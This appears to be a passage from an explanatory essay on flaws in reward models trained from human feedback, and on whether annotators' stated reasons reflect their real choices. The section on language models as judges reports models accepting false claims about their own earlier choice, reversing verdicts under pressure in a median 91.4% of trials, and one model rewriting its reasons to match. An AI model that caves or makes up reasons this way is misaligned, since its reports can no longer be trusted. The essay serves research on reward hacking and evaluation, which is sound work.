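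A reader traced the reward model's lower reward for web addresses to the training data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected output in 940 comparisons and only in the preferred output in 199. Many of those addresses may have been invented, so the annotators weren't necessarily wrong. Someone told only that web addresses lower the reward can't tell whether to object.

Another reader asked whether this was better than simply noticing that high-scoring answers are long, then lengthening an answer and checking its score. The reply was that features can reveal accidental changes, such as when shortening an answer also removes its final punctuation, which can itself affect the reward. The experiment did not compare the two approaches.

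Researchers can also build a reward model on such features from the start. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o describes the features, and the researchers sort them by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preference.

### Features that predict annotators' choices

Developers can look for faults in the comparisons before they train anything. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this in three steps:

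1. They convert both outputs of each comparison into embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical comparison.
2. GPT-5 describes each feature after reading five comparisons in which it is strong. Another language model checks the description on 300 others.
3. A regression estimates how each feature z affects the choice, while controlling for length:

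P(A preferred to B) = σ(c₀ + b·z + g·(difference in word count)).

On average, the features improved on guessing about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did. The table shows how some of them changed an output's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature of the output | Change in win rate, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | refuses the request | −31 |
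| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A developer who mixes LMArena with HH-RLHF may therefore be training on conflicting preferences about refusals.

Annotators' explanations gave some support to these features. In Community Alignment, a language model judged that 60% of written explanations matched at least one of the comparison's active features, while 33% matched one of four inactive features chosen at random. Three outside researchers also rated 47 features that predicted choices, and found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

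The regression shows correlation, so a feature may predict choices without having caused them. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their method therefore can't easily show that annotators reward confident errors. It would also be hard to use to separate the effects of size and colour in the original boxes, where the two always change together.

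### Relabelling and unlearning comparisons

Once a feature looks harmful, developers can change the labels that reward it. Movva and colleagues relabelled LMArena comparisons in which users had favoured harmful answers over refusals. They report a 37% gain in safety on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, with no loss of overall performance.

Whether relabelling corrects an error depends on which of Coyne's roles the users had. It is legitimate if they were extending the developers' own judgement, but it falsifies the data if their votes were evidence of what the public wants.

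*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a policy's bad response and looks for the training comparisons behind it. The last layer of a reward model computes the reward as a weighted sum of internal features, φ. For each training comparison, the method computes φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). It then collects comparisons, starting with those whose difference is closest to the φ of the bad response, until some weighted average of the differences equals that φ or comes as close as the training data allow. When they are equal, the response's reward is the same weighted average of the reward margins in those comparisons. The researchers treat the collected comparisons as the cause of the bad response.

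The method unlearns the comparisons by reversing the usual training steps, which raises the loss on those comparisons. It then trains the policy against the revised reward on the prompts that had bad responses, with a penalty for changing the policy's behaviour on the other prompts.

One example shows why the penalty is necessary. A user asked what to wear to an interview at a coffee shop, and the policy suggested leggings or high-rise jeans. The method traced this suggestion to a comparison about comfortable, casual trousers for girls, in which the preferred answer also recommended leggings. Unlearning that label makes the reward model worse on the trousers prompt, where the label was reasonable.

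The researchers tested the method on dialogue and summarisation, with 500 validation prompts for each. Between 24% and 29% of the responses were unsatisfactory, and the method traced them to roughly 2% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the corrected policy's response to the original's. The ranges cover four model-task combinations and two training algorithms.

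| Prompts | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those with unsatisfactory responses | 73–81% | 84–92% |
| All validation prompts | 69–75% | 32–46% |

Without the penalty, the correction fixed the bad responses and made the policy worse overall. With it, the policy also improved on new prompts.

These results don't establish that the method found the true causes. The experiments have no control that unlearns randomly chosen comparisons, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. The tracing step also treats a single response's score as meaningful, although comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

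### Who does the judging

Few of these studies ask people to inspect a reward model and then act on their objections.

| Study | Human judgement used |
| --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | existing preference labels; language models chose the biases and checked the new comparisons |
| Wehner and colleagues | none; a neural network replaced the viewer |
| *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* | the experimenter's own reading of the features |
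| Movva and colleagues | existing choices and explanations; three researchers rated the features |
| Liu and colleagues | people sorted 50 responses to set a threshold for "unsatisfactory" |

Movva and colleagues nearly complete the process of inspecting and correcting a reward model, but they themselves decided which preference was harmful. None of these five studies measures whether ordinary annotators can understand an explanation of a reward model well enough to correct it.

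### A reward model that favours length

An invented example shows how the whole loop could work. Suppose that the preferred answers in the training data made one more useful point than the rejected ones and were 50 words longer. The reward model computes

reward = a·(useful points) + c·(length in units of 50 words),

and training leaves it with a = 1 and c = 1. As with the boxes, any weights that add up to 2 would have fitted equally well.

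The developer exposes the fault by editing an answer without changing its content. He et al. illustrate padding with a question about how accurate an updated model will be. The short answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy," and the padded one repeats this in a second, longer sentence. In the invented example, adding 50 words of such padding raises the score by 1, and removing them lowers it by 1.

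A person then compares the two versions and says that the extra words add nothing. This means that length alone shouldn't count, not that shorter answers are better, since a long answer may make more points.

To make the new comparisons, the developer keeps the preferred answer from each ordinary comparison and adds 100 words of padding to the rejected one. The preferred answer still makes one more point but is now 50 words shorter, so its margin is a − c. These comparisons serve the same purpose as counterfactual pairs with swapped colours. If annotators still choose the better answer 88% of the time, both a + c and a − c must equal 2, so a = 2 and c = 0.

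The correction can also go too far. A developer who keeps only clear-cut new comparisons may get labels that favour the better answer 98% of the time. Then a − c = 4 while a + c is still 2, so a = 3 and c = −1, and the reward model penalises length. The last step of the loop should reveal this penalty.

| Longer answer, compared with the shorter one | Better answer | Chance of preferring the longer answer: before | After a good correction | After overcorrection |
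| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more point, 50 more words | longer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| One point fewer, 50 more words | shorter | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Same points, 50 more words | neither | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| One more point, 150 more words | longer | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The overcorrected model would look better if it were tested on only the first two rows. The last two rows show that it penalises harmless words and no longer scores a better answer higher when that answer needs to be longer.

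He and colleagues used much the same method for their six biases. GPT-4o inserted a bias into rejected answers, and a second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred answer was still better. For RM-Mistral-7B this produced 775 comparisons, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They also trained a control on the same total number of ordinary comparisons.

| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
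| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary comparisons only | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary and edited comparisons | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability. Most of the gain on RewardHackBench came from further training on ordinary data, but most of the gain on JudgeBiasBench came from the edited comparisons. General ability fell slightly with or without the edited comparisons.

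### Unfaithful explanations

If an explanation gives the wrong reason for a reward model's score, a person who objects to that reason will correct a fault the model doesn't have and leave the real one in place. RewardExplainer's failure rate makes this a practical concern. Suppose it attributes a high score to length when the score actually came from a confident tone. The developer would collect comparisons involving padded responses, and even though the new labels would be correct, the reward model would still favor a confident tone.

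Developers can reduce this risk by repeating the edit on many answers to test the description before they ask for a verdict. They should also check what else each edit changed, since padding may make an answer sound more thorough or polite. Even if the tests confirm a preference for length, it may not come from the annotators, since that preference also grew after Wu's random label swaps.

### Faults that people never see

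People can reject a learned feature only if someone shows it to them. If a bias affects 1% of pairs, a random sample of 50 pairs has a 61% chance of missing it. The sparse-autoencoder experiment examined the 2,000 comparisons with the largest differences in reward, out of about 160,000, so it could have missed features that matter mainly when the rewards are close.

A more serious problem is that He and colleagues keep a description of a suspected bias only when the reward model disagrees with the human label. This works well for finding sound judgements that the reward model misread. But a reward model that has learned a bias annotators share will match their labels, so the filter will usually discard evidence of that bias.

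Movva and colleagues' method can find preferences that annotators share, but someone still has to recognise which of them are mistakes. People may recognise a mistake more easily in a general rule than in a single pair of answers. An annotator who chose the answer about antibiotics for its warmth might still object to the rule "warmth makes up for a false medical claim". To test this, researchers would need to show the same people both the pairs and the rules, and count how often they reject a rule that their own choices followed.

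### Strengthening another spurious feature

Suppose the preferred answers in the length example also contained a bulleted list, while the rejected ones did not. The reward model now has a third weight, d, for lists. The original comparisons require only that a + c + d = 2, and training from equal initial weights gives each feature a weight of about 0.67.

The padded comparisons require a − c + d = 2, which removes the weight on length. The remaining constraint, a + d = 2, doesn't separate useful points from lists, so both weights rise to 1. The correction therefore removes the spurious weight on length but increases the spurious weight on lists by 50%. A test that measured only length would show that the correction had worked and miss the increase for lists.

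The developer could prevent this by adding lists to some of the rejected answers as well, but only after noticing that lists matter. Results for a whole benchmark can hide such a shift. The correction by He and colleagues raised the Skywork reward model's overall RewardHackBench score from 76.9% to 78.0%, while its score on the sycophancy questions fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. Training on ordinary comparisons lowered the sycophancy score even more, to 76.2%, so the edited comparisons probably didn't cause the drop, and changes this small could be due to chance. After each correction, developers would need to repeat the edits for every bias they know about, including those they thought they had already fixed.

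## When the stated reason is wrong

Even a careful correction can go wrong if the annotator's explanation is false. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether bats are blind. One answer is a flat yes, and the other is a hedged but correct no. An annotator picks the first because it sounds confident, but when the developer asks why, she writes "more accurate".

For an explanation to correct what a reward model learns, four premises have to hold:

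1. The annotator knows why she chose the output.
2. She writes that reason down.
3. The learner, meaning the reward model or the program that trains it, connects her words to the right feature of the outputs.
4. The reason is a good one, so outputs that satisfy it really are better.

The bat example fails at the first premise because the annotator doesn't realise that tone swayed her. If she had realised this and written "it sounds surer", only the fourth premise would have failed, and a developer reading her reason could have noticed the problem.

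### Do people know why they chose?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which psychologists influenced people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, volunteers repeated a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks. Those given a weak justification for continuing reacted less to the shocks and learned faster than those given a good one, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another, people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the writers said their opinion had not changed.

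A third experiment involved a choice more like an annotator's. As Wu recounts it, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position; they explained their choices by citing differences they believed they had seen between the pairs.

The order of responses may also affect which one annotators prefer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected comparisons with a written justification for each. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, and that stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

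Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explaining a choice often infer what would plausibly cause it, using general ideas about why people like things, instead of remembering how they decided. The stated reason will be right when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it was neither.

On this theory, the annotator would write "more accurate" whether accuracy or a confident tone had swayed her, because only accuracy is a plausible reason to prefer an answer. Explanations would then be least reliable about the biases that developers most need to find, because annotators wouldn't think of those biases as reasons.

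Psychologists have disputed how far the theory goes. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later questioned what Nisbett and Wilson meant by a mental "process" and argued that clear tests of introspection are hard to devise. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims were too strong. Many of the experiments influenced people in ways they were unlikely to suspect, so the results don't show how often the reasons people ordinarily give are wrong.

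### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Researchers can rarely check a stated reason against the real one. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by having people choose between two faces, secretly swapping the chosen face for the other, and asking them to explain their choice. By Wu's account, people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. This is called choice blindness. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

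Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people compare a language model's answers. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, each judged 20 pairs of short responses from the HH-RLHF test data. For ten of the pairs, a new page after the choice showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, it was the response the participant had rejected.

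Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. The justification page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

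Language models sorted the 200 justifications by which response they described, and Wu reports that all of these classifications were checked by hand.

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects that this is not the response chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the response swapped in | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

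Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly show people explaining a choice they hadn't made. The 69 in the second row may be honest accounts of the original choice, written from memory by people who didn't notice or didn't mention that the page was wrong. Wu argues that covert awareness makes no difference to standard training, which uses only the label. Covert awareness matters a good deal to a developer who collects explanations, because a reason that fits the original choice is still useful.

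The 91% figure may also overstate how often people failed to notice a swap. The raters counted a swap as detected only if the participant said that the response was the wrong one, so someone who only criticised the response counted as not having noticed. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu reports that 40% of participants showed some awareness, which includes these nine and the 11 who had objected at least once.

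Swaps were hard to spot because participants could not see the two responses side by side when they wrote their justifications, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both on screen. Participants' preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. A study of 50 people from one platform can't establish how often trained annotators would miss a swap.

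Wu found that people's justifications for unnoticed swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from their justifications for real choices. A developer therefore can't treat a fluent explanation as evidence that its writer knows why she chose. But choice blindness doesn't prove that people give false reasons for choices they really made, because a participant who invents a reason for a response she didn't choose might have explained her real choice truthfully.

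### Language models as judges

Replacing annotators with language models doesn't guarantee the first premise either. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two responses and explain their choice, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

This was an easy test, because each model's first answer was still in its input. In a second version, that answer contained only the model's choice, without reasons. Four of the fifteen models then accepted false claims significantly more often, and one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected almost every false claim. Wu concludes that some models compare the claim with their own earlier wording, while others go back to the responses.

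In a third version, the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median reversal rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu excluded the other two models because a coding error had altered their instructions. Some of these reversals may have corrected a bad first choice, but a rate this high can't come from weighing the objection on its merits.

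In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 first dismissed a response as "unhelpful and repetitive". After the experimenter told the model that it had preferred that response, the model called it "focused, clear, and relevant". This was the only failure in 100 pilot trials, so it shows that a model can reverse its reasons but not that this is common. The fifteen models are older than the strongest models available by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

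### Knowing a reason and writing it down

An annotator may know her reason and still not give it. More than a third of the justifications for Wu's swapped choices, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to use.

An annotator may also give the reason she thinks the developer wants. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* guidelines ranked the qualities annotators should reward, with following instructions first and correctness second. Annotators were to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer a response that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer. The last rule discourages rewarding false confidence. But any such list also shows annotators which reasons are acceptable, so an annotator who chose a response for its tone could cite correctness without meaning to deceive anyone.

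### Does asking for a reason improve the choice?

A reason that nobody reads can still be useful if having to write it makes annotators choose more carefully. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) tested this by having workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search, then comparing their judgements with those of trained assessors. Some workers gave only a rating, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it.

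| What workers provided | Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of five workers combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating only | 65% | 86% |
| Rating and copied passage | 80% | 92% |
| Rating and copied passage, ignoring ratings whose passages overlapped little with others | not applicable | 96% |

The results in the second row don't use the content of the passages, so the improvement over the first row came purely from asking workers for them. Experienced workers took only slightly longer, 29 seconds per page instead of 27. The results in the third row use the content as well. Workers who judged correctly tended to copy similar sentences, so a passage unlike the others was a sign of a mistake.

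In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) suggest two reasons why requiring workers to copy a supporting passage helps. It prompts them to think, and finding a passage to support a random rating takes at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. The study used copied passages rather than free text because a program can check that the passage occurs on the page. Careless workers may also have avoided the more demanding task, which would raise accuracy without making anyone more careful.

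The workers had to find evidence for their judgement, which other people can check, but they didn't have to know why they had reached it. These results therefore support asking annotators for evidence, but they don't show that annotators can report the causes of their choices.

Developers of preference data similarly claim that annotators evaluate more carefully when they must give written reasons. Wang and colleagues, who devised the measure of rationale consistency, credit the HelpSteer papers with showing this. *HelpSteer2-Preference* can't test the claim, because it has no comparison group of annotators who gave only a choice. Agreement between its annotators was initially moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.88 only after the researchers removed outlying judgements and comparisons without a clear winner.

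#### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Psychologists have found the opposite effect in matters of taste. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who did not. In a second study of 243 students choosing among college courses, analysing reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion.

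People may notice what is easy to put into words and then adjust their preference to match. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who likes a Monet but, when she tries to say why, can think only that the colours are unpleasant and haystacks are dull. She may then decide that she doesn't much like it.

They also acknowledge the obvious objection that people in the jam study were entitled to disagree with the experts, so they tested whether people were happy with their own choices. Forty-three students rated five posters and took one home. Of those who had not analysed their reasons, 95% chose an art print over a humorous poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choices.

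These results are compatible with McDonnell and colleagues' findings because the tasks were very different. A worker judging whether a web page is relevant can copy the evidence from the page, but the appeal of a painting is much harder to quote. Requiring reasons may therefore improve judgements about whether an answer is correct or follows instructions, but harm judgements about whether a poem is moving. An earlier study by Wilson and others found that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not, so expert annotators may be less vulnerable to this effect.

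Timing could also matter. The students wrote their reasons before choosing, whereas Wu's participants chose first. Asking for a reason afterwards can't change a choice already recorded, but annotators who expect the question may start to favour outputs that are easy to defend. To measure the effect on preference data, a developer could randomly assign annotators to give a reason before choosing, after choosing, or not at all.

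### From the annotator's words to a feature

The third premise can fail even when the reason is true. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to write an annotator's justification and then the verdict. It scored 88.1 on the RewardBench test, compared with 90.0 for the same model trained to give only the verdict.

The model trained on justifications did better than the other on the part of the test closest to the training data, which separates good answers from very good ones, scoring 82.2 against 80.0. It did worse on mathematics and programming, scoring 84.9 against 90.9. The researchers suggest that a model may learn why one response is better more effectively from the choices than from people's written explanations. They add that their dataset was small, about 6,600 tasks, and that more structured explanations might give a different result.

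A model can learn to reproduce an explanation without learning what it refers to. For example, it can learn that annotators often write "more accurate" about the answer they prefer, but not how to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

#### The annotator who trusts a confident tone

A small calculation shows what can happen to the bat annotator's reason. Let accuracy be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and let confidence be 1 for an assertive answer and 0 for a hedged one. The reward is

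reward = a·accuracy + c·confidence.

Suppose every comparison pairs an assertive answer with a hedged one. Exactly one of the two is true, and it is the assertive one in three-quarters of comparisons. The annotator picks the assertive answer 88% of the time whether or not it is true, and always writes "more accurate" as the reason.

If a is the reward model's weight on accuracy and c is its weight on confidence, the assertive answer's margin is a + c when it is true and c − a when it is false. Both margins must equal 2 to match the annotator's choices, so training on the comparisons alone gives a = 0 and c = 2, which means the model rewards confidence and ignores accuracy.

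ReCouPLe assumes that reasons are reliable, but adding her reason may change nothing, because the model still has to learn from the comparisons what "accurate" means. With no other information, it fits the same two margins and reaches the same weights, so what it labels "accurate" is really confidence. A real language model has learned something about accuracy from other text, so it would probably end up with a mixture of accuracy and confidence.

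The result is different if a program can check the facts independently. Peng and colleagues' method would assume that tone is irrelevant, since the annotator never mentions it, and add a copy of each comparison with the tones swapped. The true answer wins 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12 ≈ 69% of the original comparisons. With the copies added, it wins 69% of the time whether it is assertive or hedged. So a + c and a − c both equal log(0.69 / 0.31) ≈ 0.80, which gives a = 0.80 and c = 0.

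Her stated reason, accuracy, did not explain her choice, but it was the standard she meant to apply. A learner that can measure accuracy independently can use that standard to correct her choice, just as swapping colours could correct the annotator who mistook red boxes for large ones.

This works only because the assertive answer was usually true. If it were true in only a quarter of the comparisons, the same method would give a = −0.80, and the reward model would favour false answers. Developers can't assume that assertive answers are usually true, since Hosking and colleagues found more factual errors in them than in cautious ones.

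The table compares these results with what happens if she writes "it sounds surer". The last row assumes that the new annotators pick the true answer 88% of the time.

| What she writes | How the learner or developer uses it | Weight on accuracy | Weight on confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Trains on her choices | 0 | 2 |
| "More accurate" | Learns from her choices what "accurate" means | 0 | 2 |
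| "More accurate" | Checks facts independently and exchanges the tones | 0.80 | 0 |
| "It sounds surer" | Accepts the reason and treats accuracy as irrelevant | 0 | 2 |
| "It sounds surer" | Rejects the reason and has people who check the facts relabel the comparisons | 2 | 0 |

An annotator's honest explanation doesn't correct the error by itself. A program that accepts every stated reason would treat "it sounds surer" as an instruction to reward confidence, so someone has to read the reason and decide it is bad.

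If the reward gives confidence a weight of 2, training at an optimisation pressure of β = 2 would multiply the odds of an assertive answer by e⁴ ≈ 55. A policy that started out assertive 30% of the time would become assertive 96% of the time, regardless of the facts.

The false reason also makes the fault harder to find. A developer who sees that a reward model gives higher rewards for confidence can object, but has no apparent reason to if the score is attributed to accuracy. A generative reward model trained to match annotators' reasons as well as their verdicts could likewise learn to label confident answers as accurate.

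### Checking a reason that someone has given

For the fourth premise, developers need a way to identify bad reasons. McDonnell and colleagues tested one by showing reviewers the web page, the first worker's rating and the passage the worker had copied. The reviewers could confirm or change the rating. The researchers report that this review corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones.

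That figure probably describes four reviewers combined, because it implies that 96% of the final ratings were correct, which matches the accuracy reported for one worker and four reviewers. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%. The study had no group of reviewers who saw the rating without the passage, so some of the benefit may come from having more people look at the page.

A reviewer can reject the reason "it sounds surer" immediately, but has to research the question before rejecting "more accurate". Developers could make the second reason easier to check by asking annotators for evidence instead of a general verdict. An annotator who must name the claim she checked and quote a source for it would have trouble defending the answer that bats are blind. She might discover her mistake while looking for the quotation.

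Explanations can also reveal a wrongly recorded choice. In Wu's experiment, 87 of the 200 justifications either objected to the swap or described the response originally chosen, so comparing reasons with recorded choices might catch up to 44% of such mistakes. But the 21% of justifications that fitted the swapped response would seem to confirm the wrong record. The comparison would also raise some false alarms, and Wu's results don't show how many.

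The next table applies this to the kinds of error that can enter a reward model.

| Case | Example | What she might write | What the explanation does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread judgement | She picks the large red box for its size, and the reward model learns colour | "It is larger" | Corrects the reward model if the learner can recognise size separately from colour |
| Random error | She clicks on the wrong answer | A reason that describes the other answer | Exposes the mistake if the reason is specific and someone compares it with the recorded choice |
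| Systematic error, disclosed | She picks a false answer for its confident tone and knows it | "It sounds surer" | Lets a person reject the reason, but reinforces the error if a program accepts it |
| Systematic error, undisclosed | She picks the same answer for its tone without realising it | "More accurate" | Hides the error unless someone checks the facts independently |
| Missing information | She doesn't know that colds are viral | "Antibiotics cure colds" | Shows which fact she lacks, so the developer can supply it and ask again |
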